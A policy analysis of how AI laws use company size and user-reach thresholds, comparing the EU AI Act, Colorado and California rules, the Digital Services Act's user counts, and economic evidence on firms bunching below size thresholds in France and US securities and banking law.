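The EU AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems apply to companies no matter how few people they employ. A small supplier of hiring software must still manage risks, check its data and allow for human oversight. Its size affects how much paperwork it must produce and how large a fine it can face.

At first this relief was for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus extended much of it to *small mid-caps*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that have outgrown the smaller category but employ fewer than 750 people. They must also have no more than €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. The measures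 now open to both groups include:

- simplified templates for technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept
- more proportionate expectations for quality management
- priority access to *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision
- lower caps on fines

For breaches of most high-risk duties, the act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a company that qualifies for relief. A business with €4 million in turnover therefore faces at most €120,000. A small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover faces at most €4.5 million, but if it grew to 750 employees on the same turnover, the maximum would rise to €15 million.

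The EU extended the relief partly to soften an earlier jump of this kind. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reasons that growing companies suddenly meet the rules for large enterprises while their administrative problems still resemble those of small ones. Moving the line from 250 to 750 employees helps companies between the two figures, but it also creates a new line. (Evidence from other fields on whether firms stay small to avoid such lines comes later.)

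The same amendments include a change closer to Colorado's approach. The act had required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI. The EU found that this duty particularly burdened smaller enterprises and weakened it for companies of every size, which now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding. This avoids a size threshold, but it also relieves large companies that could have met the original duty.

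### Employee minimums in US discrimination law

American discrimination law has used employee thresholds for decades. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. The Americans with Disabilities Act has the same minimum, and the minimum under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act is 20. Title VII's minimum was 25 until Congress lowered it in 1972.

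Employers below these minimums are entirely exempt. A 12-person company that rejects every applicant of one religion doesn't violate Title VII, though it may violate state law. Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, for example, has no employee minimum. A separate federal statute, Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in contracts, including job contracts, whatever the employer's size. But it covers only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove when software has learned a pattern that nobody chose.

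Title VII covers an employer only if it had at least 15 employees on each working day in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year, so a few temporary hires at Christmas don't change its status. Under Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, such hires could end a deployer's small-business exemption, because it had to stay below 50 employees at all times.

An employer's size also limits the damages it can owe. In intentional discrimination cases under Title VII, each person who sues can recover up to $50,000 in compensatory and punitive damages from an employer with 15 to 100 employees. The limit rises in steps to $300,000 for an employer with more than 500, and it does not include back pay. It resembles the EU's caps on fines but applies to each claimant, so a small employer that discriminates against many people can still owe a great deal.

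Title VII applies a different test to employment agencies. It covers an agency that regularly finds workers for at least one employer with 15 or more employees, even if the agency itself has only three. Congress evidently saw that an agency's own headcount is a poor guide to how many people's jobs it can affect. Colorado's 2024 exemption, by contrast, counted only the deployer's own employees.

### A 30-person recruiter with 100,000 applicants

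Suppose a recruitment agency with 30 full-time staff fills jobs in Colorado for other companies. It buys screening software, which scores 100,000 Colorado residents a year and rejects 95,000 of them before anyone reads their applications. The agency uses the software as the supplier intended and doesn't use its own records to train it.

| Rule | Number that matters | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
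| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed before it applied) | 50 employees | Use reasonable care; send notices and reasons; hear appeals; report discrimination. No programme or impact assessment |
| Failed Colorado bill | 250 employees, or $5 million in revenue | Nothing under the act |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | None | Post and send notices; correct data; offer human review where commercially reasonable; keep records |
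| EU AI Act, for a similar agency in Europe | None for coverage; 250 and 750 employees for relief | Follow the supplier's instructions; oversee and monitor the system; tell applicants about it |
| Title VII | 15 employees, at a client | Not discriminate. No notices or tests |

Under the 2024 act, the agency's remaining duties would have grown with the number of applicants. If 2% of rejected applicants had appealed, it would have had 1,900 appeals a year. At 15 minutes each, these would have taken about 475 hours, or roughly a quarter of one person's job, which is manageable but not trivial for a firm with 30 staff. The agency would also have lost its exemption if the software had begun to learn from its recruiters' choices of candidates.

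SB 26-189 requires the agency to write to each of the 95,000 rejected applicants within 30 days and describe the part the software played. The agency can probably automate most of these messages. The new law also protects more people than the 2024 act, which covered only Colorado residents. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* notes that an affected "consumer" can be anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, so someone in Texas applying for a job in Denver would have the same rights.

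A European agency of this size would gain less from the EU's relief than one might expect from the list. Technical documentation and quality management are mainly the supplier's duties, so the main benefit for a deployer is the lower cap on fines. The high-risk duties for hiring tools don't begin until 2 December 2027. Orrick notes that they won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them, so an agency that keeps its old software could remain exempt from those duties for years.

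Zweifel-Keegan says California's and Colorado's rules have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers, so a small agency in California could have no duties while one in Colorado has several.

### Fixed costs and the rejected applicant

Small businesses have a real complaint about fixed costs, although the size of those costs is unknown. Crenshaw objects that Colorado's attorney general has published no quantitative estimate of what the new rules will cost businesses. If a risk management programme and impact assessment cost any deployer $40,000 a year, the agency would pay as much as a manufacturer that has 3,000 employees and screens 2,000 applicants.

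| | Agency | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 30 | 3,000 |
| Applicants screened | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per employee | about $1,300 | about $13 |
| Cost per applicant | $0.40 | $20 |

The agency's costs are a hundred times higher than the manufacturer's per employee but fifty times lower per applicant. The 2024 act would have imposed these costs on the manufacturer and exempted the agency. The per-employee comparison is the relevant one if the aim is to keep small firms solvent, but the per-applicant comparison matters more if the aim is to put safeguards where they protect the most people.

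Compliance costs could also slow the adoption of AI, because a small firm might give up a useful tool instead of paying a lawyer. That would hurt applicants if the software was fairer than the firm's staff, who can also be biased when they skim applications at the end of a long day, but help them if it was less fair. The 2024 act never applied, so there is no record of how many firms it would have deterred.

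The argument against these exemptions is that a rejected applicant loses the same job whether the employer has 30 staff or 3,000. A small employer can be a large part of a local job market, and an applicant can't be expected to know its head count before applying. Software also undermines the usual defense of the exemptions, which is that small employers make few decisions, so exempting them leaves out few people. That was a fair assumption when a person had to read each application, because a firm needed more staff to reject more people. With software, a firm can reject more people without adding staff. An agency with 60 employees could have qualified for the 2024 exemption by replacing 20 of them with the system that the act was meant to regulate. Counting the people affected instead of employees would avoid this problem but create others.

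The 2024 exemption was still easier to defend than the 250-employee proposal, because applicants kept their notices and appeals. Its main defect was that it could allow the use of software nobody had assessed. Requiring the developer to assess the software would have helped, because a developer can test a product once and spread the cost over all its customers, while a thousand small agencies would each have to repeat the work. Customers would then need to assess only their own changes.

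Colorado has moved away from that solution. SB 26-189 requires developers to disclose known limitations and risks, but it drops the old requirement to describe how they evaluated a system for discrimination. Goodwin expects many companies to test anyway, because both developers and deployers can face claims under existing discrimination law and can't use a contract to shift liability for their own conduct. This is plausible for a large supplier with a legal department. The 30-person agency has a similar incentive but is less able to test. An applicant notified that software helped reject them still can't tell whether it rejects people of their age or race more often than others.

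## Number of users and people affected

A law that counted the people affected, instead of employees, would first have to settle which people to count. Suppose the 30-person recruitment agency in the previous section bought its screening software from a supplier, which had built it on a general-purpose model rented from a developer. *Reach* is the number of people or organisations that use a model or product or feel its effects. In this case it could be anything from 1 to 100,000, or a number nobody knows:

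| Measure | What it counts here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business users | Firms in this chain with an account at the model's developer | 1 (the supplier) |
| Monthly active users | People at the agency who operate the software | Up to 30 |
| People subject to decisions | Applicants scored in a year | 100,000 |
| Use through other firms' products | Everyone who uses any product built on the model | Unknown to the developer |

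Some EU laws set thresholds based on the number of business users and monthly users, and California's privacy law has one based on the number of people whose data a firm trades. Colorado's fairness laws have no such threshold and apply from the first consequential decision.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the factors the European Commission must consider before it designates a model as posing systemic risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

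The presumption at 10,000 business users is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP, which brings duties automatically. A provider that reaches 10,000 business users has met only one factor on a list, and its duties don't change unless the Commission designates the model.

It is also unclear whether reach alone could justify designating a model as having systemic risk. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* allows this for a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models, which suggests that impact is enough. But the act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular model with unremarkable capabilities could therefore argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

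The number of business customers is a rough measure of a model's impact. A model that 12,000 bakeries use to write posters would meet the presumption, while one that 40 banks use to answer questions from 60 million customers would not. The Commission could still take those 60 million customers into account.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

To use these factors, the Commission needs a count of a particular model's users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, proposes a method. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot. People who read an AI-written article, or whose email passes through an AI spam filter, don't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would count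 toward the reach of every major model. The definition also excludes the 100,000 job applicants, because they don't interact directly with the software that scores them.

The study focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation, or fills its stories with gender stereotypes, does little damage in one conversation but could gradually change what a society believes over millions of them. A model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the harms it does cause are almost certainly happening already.

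Under their proposal, whoever makes a model available would report its number of users each month. This could be the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model or a firm with an app built on it. The reports would give separate figures for:

- registered users of an app or website
- unique internet addresses, where people can use the service without registering
- account holders whose own software sends requests to the model through an *application programming interface* (API)

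A person would count as a user only if they sent more than a minimum number of requests in the month, which would exclude one-off visitors. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to be some thousands of users per firm, which would cover hundreds of firms. A model's total number of users would affect its classification only at a much higher threshold, probably in the millions. The researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because there is little public information on how many people use each model.

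They reject two easier methods. Surveys would fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads or social media mentions, don't show how many people used a model in a given month or whether those users were in the EU.

The proposal looks workable, but the totals could be less accurate than the study suggests. The study treats double counting as negligible, yet someone who uses the same model in a chatbot, an email program and a work tool would count three times. Counting each version separately can understate the number of users, because a developer that replaces its model every few months might never have many users on any one version, even if its service is enormous.

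The duties might not suit the problem either. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with the draft code of practice for systemic-risk models. The four main risks in that draft all came from advanced capabilities. Reports on a model's risks could cover bias, but protecting its weights from theft would not reduce bias. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a reach criterion could burden more companies and draw attention away from the most capable models. They don't say whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks, or whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the monthly reports.

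### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The EU has more experience counting users under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online intermediaries. The threshold for the DSA's strictest duties is 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, or 10% of the EU's population. The European Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, according to the Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

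Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months. A person counts as active after seeing content on the service once in the month, even without an account or a purchase. The Commission then designates the services above the threshold of 45 million users, and their extra duties begin four months later. According to Legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, which reproduces the act's text, the Commission can rely on information other than a company's own figure, and it must end a designation after the service has spent a full year below the threshold. In May 2025 it ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, after finding that the site had fallen below the threshold.

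The system can respond quickly to growth. The shopping site Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it in May 2024. By October 2024, it had about 94 million monthly users. The Commission concluded in 2025 that the threshold was well calibrated, although it runs the system it was assessing.

Companies have disputed how users are counted more than the threshold itself. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, and only the other sellers' part is a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of Zalando's 83 million users. Zalando estimated from sales that the platform part had about 30 million, which would have put it below the threshold. The two kinds of product often appeared on the same page, so Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own products. The General Court of the European Union let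 the Commission count everyone (*The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reported that Zalando planned to appeal.

The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines), updated in November 2026, still includes Zalando, which now reports 26.8 million users for other sellers' content and 74.5 million for its retail business. LinkedIn's entry lists 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million logged-out visits. Adding the two figures would be wrong because one person can make many visits, but ignoring the visits would leave out people who read the site without an account.

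Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's own counts of their users, which it had used to set their supervisory fees. In September 2025, the General Court of the European Union annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have adopted its counting method through a more formal procedure, but it kept the fees in effect for the time being. The judges did not decide whether data from outside companies were a fair basis for the count (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). Five months later, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made a standard method a lower priority. The EU has therefore enforced a user threshold for more than three years without a binding method for counting users.

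### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. The designation will require OpenAI, from January 2027, to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates for society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

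The user numbers cover only ChatGPT's web search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The Commission's list gives 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, or roughly two in five people in the EU.

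The DSA applies to intermediaries, which pass on other people's content or help people find it. A chatbot that writes its own answers doesn't clearly fit that description, but the Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. A chatbot with 100 million users but no web search might therefore fall outside the strictest rules.

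Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, but think the risk assessment could extend to the chat function as a "related system". The Commission had not published its decision by early November, so outsiders couldn't check its wording.

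### Consumer counts in California privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act uses a count of people to decide which businesses it covers. A for-profit company that does business in California is covered if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has annual revenue above a threshold that rises with inflation, set at $26.625 million in January 2025.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 California residents or households a year.
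- It earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The California Consumer Privacy Act originally set this threshold at 50,000 consumers, households or devices. In 2020, California's voters raised it to 100,000 and removed devices from the count. The threshold can still cover very small firms. A free app that passes its users' data to advertisers would reach it in a year with about 274 new Californian users a day.

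The same conditions decide who must follow California's rules on automated decisions. The law counts people whose data a company buys, sells or shares, and "sharing" means disclosing data for targeted advertising. A small recruiter could score 100,000 Californians without doing any of these things. If its revenue were also low, the rules would not cover it, even though its software might affect as many people as a covered company's.

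### Ordinary harm and its limits

The best argument for measuring reach is that many ordinary harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot's bad medical advice injures one user in 10,000 each month, it will injure 5 people a month with 50,000 users and 5,000 with 50 million. Neither training compute nor head count would show the difference. Röttger and colleagues prefer user numbers to revenue or head count because a very small company can serve many people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, likewise linked the new designations to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society" (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)).

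Even for ordinary harm, the total depends on how much each person is harmed as well as on the number of users. A translation app with 50 million users may do less damage than a tool that recommends drug doses for 200,000 patients. Röttger and colleagues leave such critical uses out of their study.

User numbers are also known only after release. By the time the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI was reporting more than three times the threshold of 45 million users. Such a delay may be tolerable for a harm that builds up slowly, because the company can still change the product. But user numbers can't help anyone decide whether to release a model in the first place.

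A model that only its developer's staff use has almost no reach, even if it writes most of the company's code and would be dangerous if stolen. User counts also don't measure how much work each person gives a model, so an employee who runs 10,000 AI agents from one account counts as one user.

A small user base doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since one malicious user may be enough. The number of users also affects this risk. If one user in 10 million wanted to build a weapon, a model with 100 million users would have about ten such users, and one with 100,000 would probably have none. But that assumes malicious users are spread evenly across models. Someone planning an attack would look for the model that helped most, even if it had few users.

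### A popular app built on another company's model

Suppose a 12-person start-up has a homework app with 20 million monthly users in the EU. The app sends users' questions to another company's model through an API.

If a start-up's app has 20 million users and runs on another company's model, the start-up counts as only one business customer towards the threshold of 10,000 in Annex XIII. The annex also mentions registered end-users, but it is unclear whether that includes people who registered with the app rather than with the model's developer. The draft code of practice counted people who used a model through other products, which suggests that it does. Under the Joint Research Centre's proposal, the start-up would report its 20 million users and the regulator would add them to the model's total.

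If a start-up's app has 20 million users, they could help turn the model it runs on into a systemic-risk model, but the resulting duties would fall on the model's developer. The developer can correct a bias in the model. The start-up would have no new duties under those rules, even though it decides how the app presents answers to children. If it switched to a rival developer's model, all 20 million users would immediately count toward the rival's total instead.

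The DSA applies to the service, so changing the app's model would make no difference. The app has fewer than 45 million users, too few to be covered, and even with 60 million it would be covered only if it counted as a search engine or a platform.

### A downloadable model with unknown users

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reliably count its users, because people can run copies on their own computers without registering. The model might have no registered business users while thousands of firms depend on it. Download figures don't help much, because a single download can serve a whole company or never be used.

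The proposed monthly reports would count only some of the model's users. Suppose three cloud companies host the model for 4.5 million people in the EU, and another 2,000 firms run it on their own servers for 1,500 employees each. If firms with fewer than 5,000 users don't have to report, the reports would cover 4.5 million users and omit 3 million. The model would then fall below a threshold of 5 million users, even though it has 7.5 million. Röttger and colleagues also exclude people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect such use to add little to the total. That may no longer hold as capable models come to fit on ordinary laptops.

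Even with an accurate count, the regulator would have limited options. It could require the developer to assess the model and fix the next version, but the developer cannot update or withdraw the copies people already have.

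## What size thresholds have done in other fields of law

Most AI thresholds are too new to show how companies respond to them. Size thresholds in employment, securities, banking and merger law are much older, and economists have studied whether firms deliberately stay below them and what happens among the firms they don't cover.

### How economists measure bunching

*Bunching* is an unusual concentration of firms just below a threshold. Researchers measure it by comparing the actual number of firms there with an estimate of how many there would be without the threshold. Firm sizes usually follow a smooth pattern, with slightly fewer firms at each larger size, so researchers can make this estimate by fitting a curve to sizes well away from the threshold. They can also use records from years before the threshold existed.

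Suppose a country imposes new duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and a few years later its records look like this:

| Employees | Firms the smooth curve predicts | Firms in the records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 106 | 110 | +4 |
| 48 | 104 | 120 | +16 |
| 49 | 102 | 172 | +70 |
| 50 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 51 | 98 | 78 | −20 |
| 52 | 96 | 86 | −10 |

There are 90 more firms than expected just below the threshold of 50 employees and 90 fewer at or just above it. This suggests that 90 firms that would have had 50 to 52 employees stayed below the threshold.

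The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what the duties cost a firm. The firms that gave up the most would have had 52 employees but stopped at 49. If three more employees would have earned such a firm $30,000 a year in profit, the duties must cost it about that much, because a firm with more to gain from growing would have accepted them. A firm that would have 80 employees without the duties would lose far more by shrinking to 49, so it complies.

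The cost estimated from firms bunching below a threshold is the law's cost to the firm, minus any benefit to the firm. It leaves out benefits to workers, investors and the public, so bunching can't show whether a law is worth having. The method also assumes that firms' recorded sizes are accurate.

### France's 50-employee rules

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, firms of that size had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. They also had to send the labour ministry monthly details of their employment contracts, and it cost them more to dismiss ten or more people at once.

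*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. In many countries, firm sizes follow a *power law*, which means that on a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of firms falls in a straight line as size increases. France departed from this pattern around 50 employees, with more firms than expected at about 46 to 49 employees and fewer than expected at 50 to 58. Above that range, the number of firms again followed a straight line, but at a lower level.

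If crossing the threshold imposed only a fixed cost, the line would show a bulge and a gap and then return to its old level. Instead it stays lower, which suggests a cost that grows with each worker. Garicano and colleagues put that cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. On this estimate, a firm that hired its fiftieth employee took on costs worth about a fifth of an average worker's annual pay, and each further hire added another 2.3% of that pay. The result depends heavily on how quickly firms are assumed to become less efficient as they expand, and other assumptions gave figures between 0.7% and 5.9%.

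*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) modelled the rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax after that. The one-off cost cannot explain all of the clustering just below 50, because Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had already been above the threshold in the previous five years still clustered at 49.

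"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that labor rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment. The loss would have been 1.3% if wages had been free to fall. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without taking on the duties. The estimate leaves out wider benefits, such as public health savings if safety committees prevent accidents.

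The rules may also have discouraged innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size but dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below that size might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the economists also examined how patenting changed when foreign demand for a firm's exports grew. Manufacturers generally patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

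Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to minor improvements. A firm that expected a breakthrough could grow far beyond 50 employees, so the duties mattered less to its decision whether to innovate.

### False head counts

Some of the French bunching may come from firms under-reporting their size rather than staying small. The tax records contain the number of employees that each firm declared. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated that number from social security records, which list every job's start date, end date and hours, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

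The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they really had rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on. Errors of every size were most common when they brought the declared number to exactly 49, a pattern that honest miscounting would not produce.

A false employee count on the tax form carried little risk, because it generally didn't change the firm's tax bill. Legally, it shouldn't have changed the firm's employment duties either, since these depended on a separate count, in full-time equivalents. But outsiders couldn't calculate that count without details of every contract, while the declared count was often public. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) point out that a union looking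 for companies that ought to have a works council could see only the declared count.

The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when their declared size reached 50, but didn't jump when their actual size reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time-equivalent employees had not filed a report of a works council election.

Garicano and colleagues had considered this objection and thought large-scale cheating unlikely. They pointed to France's 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and found that firms near the threshold also had longer working hours and higher investment per worker, which a false head count would not seem to explain. They reported similar cost estimates from social security data. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the inspectors look for undeclared workers and have no reason to check the head count on the tax form. The investment evidence is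 also weaker than it looks, because a firm that leaves workers out of its head count will appear to invest more per worker.

The staircase is strong evidence that much of the peak came from misreporting, which makes the 3.4% estimate doubtful. The innovation result uses the same declared sizes, but misreporting doesn't obviously explain it. Firms that hide workers are larger than they seem, and larger firms patent more, so misreporting alone should have raised the patent rate at 49. It could have lowered the rate only if the firms that misreported patented unusually little.

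In AI law, the French evidence applies most directly to employee thresholds, such as the 50-employee exemption in Colorado's repealed 2024 act or the EU's thresholds at 250 and 750 employees. These rules affect many ordinary businesses that hire a few people at a time. But the incentive to stay below the threshold is weaker than in France, because the French duties covered a firm's whole workforce, while a Colorado business could have avoided the paperwork by not using AI for consequential decisions.

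The misreporting has a closer parallel in laws on frontier models. Developers calculate their own training compute, and outsiders can rarely check the result. If a threshold depends on that number, some developers may underreport it instead of using less compute.

Bunching would be much harder to detect among AI models. French researchers had hundreds of firms at each size, but there may be only a few dozen models above 10^26 operations worldwide. Suppose a smooth curve predicts three models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, and six appear. If every developer ignored the threshold, six or more would still appear about one time in twelve. Outside estimates of compute are also often too rough to show whether a model is above the threshold.

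Training runs also grow in large steps. A French firm could stay at 49 employees by putting off one hire, but a developer chooses the size of a run months ahead, and each run may be several times larger than the last. The incentive to stay at a compute threshold therefore depends on how close the planned run is to it. If the best plan calls for 2.5 × 10^26 operations, staying at 10^26 means giving up 60% of the compute. Based on the average relationship Mertens and colleagues found between compute and test scores, a model that would have answered half the questions correctly would then answer about 42% correctly. A developer whose best plan calls for 1.1 × 10^26 operations would lose less than one percentage point.

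### The $75 million line for audits

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies on US stock markets to assess their company's *internal controls*, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to report on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed both duties for companies whose *public float*, the market value of the shares held by people who don't control the company, was below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's report.

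Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the delay to separate the effects of Section 404 from other changes affecting small companies. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on balance it reduced small companies' market value.

The threshold also gave companies a reason to stay small. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared companies already below the threshold with companies already above it, before and after the act. The companies above it were a useful comparison because they had little to gain from shrinking slightly. For most of the period, they could leave the stricter category only if both their float and their revenue were below $25 million for two years in a row.

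After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later, relative to this comparison group. Those with floats of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies, and they were more likely to increase payments to shareholders. Exempt companies also released more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC's test used the share price on the last day of that quarter, so a temporary fall in the price could keep a company below the threshold.

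In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied the $75 million line and two others, at $25 million and $700 million, that brought different disclosure and governance duties. They found bunching at all three. A 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues reported bunching at each line only in the years when that line had legal effect.

A company can't control its share price precisely, so bunching in public float is spread over a range instead of forming a spike. Ewens and colleagues therefore measured the whole bulge. They plotted the share of companies below each size, compared that curve with the one for years without the threshold, and used the area between the two:

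distance above the line ≈ √(2 × area ÷ density)

Here, density is the expected concentration of companies at the threshold. The formula treats the bulge as a triangle whose base is the distance and whose height is the density times the distance. The result is how far above the line the largest company that held back would otherwise have been. For the $75 million line, the draft put that company's natural float at about $95 million.

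To go from $95 million to $75 million, the company had to replace a good deal of its share capital with debt. The draft used earlier estimates of the cost of excess debt to calculate that avoiding Section 404 and its accompanying filing deadlines was worth about $122,000 a year. At a 7% discount rate, a permanent cost of that size has a present value of about $1.7 million, or 1.8% of $95 million. The published study gives a range of 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the three thresholds.

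Companies had told the SEC in a survey that Section 404 cost much more. Among those with floats between $75 million and $250 million, the median answer was $510,000 a year. The survey left out any benefit to the company, such as cheaper borrowing, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate, and a legislature setting an AI threshold should treat industry cost estimates with similar caution.

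Gao and colleagues and Ewens and colleagues both found that companies near the line paid out more cash and released more bad news, but they disagree about whether investment fell. Ewens and colleagues found more borrowing and no clear fall in investment. Their result is probably the better guide to how companies avoided crossing a line, because they compared companies in a narrow band around each one. However, Gao and colleagues studied only the first years after the act, when companies may have reacted more sharply. Most companies stayed just below a line for only a few years, and bunching at $75 million had almost disappeared by 2010–2015.

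Compliance costs had a limited effect on whether companies went public at all. The draft examined 21,066 companies backed by venture capital. Without the estimated costs, such a company's annual chance of going public after 2000 would have been 1.4% instead of 0.95%. That difference accounts for only 7.4% of the fall in this chance since the 1990s, which business groups had often blamed on regulation.

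Companies that comply with a rule may also innovate less. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents than those that could delay compliance, especially if they were short of money. These companies were above the threshold and had accepted the duties, whereas the drop in patenting in France was among firms staying just below the threshold to avoid them. Counting firms near a threshold would not detect the effect on companies that comply.

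Section 404 is a close model for the audits that Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028. Much of its cost is fixed, so it burdens smaller companies more. Gao and colleagues also describe a shortage of qualified auditors in the first year, when small companies had to compete with large ones for them. AI audits could face the same shortage, since few people have audited a safety framework.

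AI developers should have much less reason to stay below a threshold, because complying costs little compared with what they spend and earn. Suppose the duties for large frontier developers in California and New York cost $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. Giving up more than $10 million in revenue would then cost more than the duties, so only a company on course for $500 million to $510 million would have a reason to keep its revenue below the $500 million threshold. If its revenue were growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did in 2024, it would cross that range in about three days.

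This calculation assumes that a company can stay below the threshold only by earning less. It might also restructure on paper, which is usually cheaper, as the companies that swapped shares for debt found.

### Bank assets and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank faced limits on debit card fees, supervision by a new consumer agency, and a duty to test how it would cope with a recession. At $50 billion, the Federal Reserve had to apply stricter rules, such as those on capital and *liquidity*, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals.

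Banks seem to have responded to both thresholds. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below them grew more slowly after the act. New York Community Bancorp stayed close to $50 billion for several years, then agreed in 2015 to buy a competitor, Astoria Financial. The deal would have taken it well past the threshold, but later fell through. If a bank is going to bear the fixed costs of a higher tier, it makes sense to cross by a wide margin. A developer deciding whether to exceed 10^26 operations has a similar reason to avoid a training run that only just crosses that threshold.

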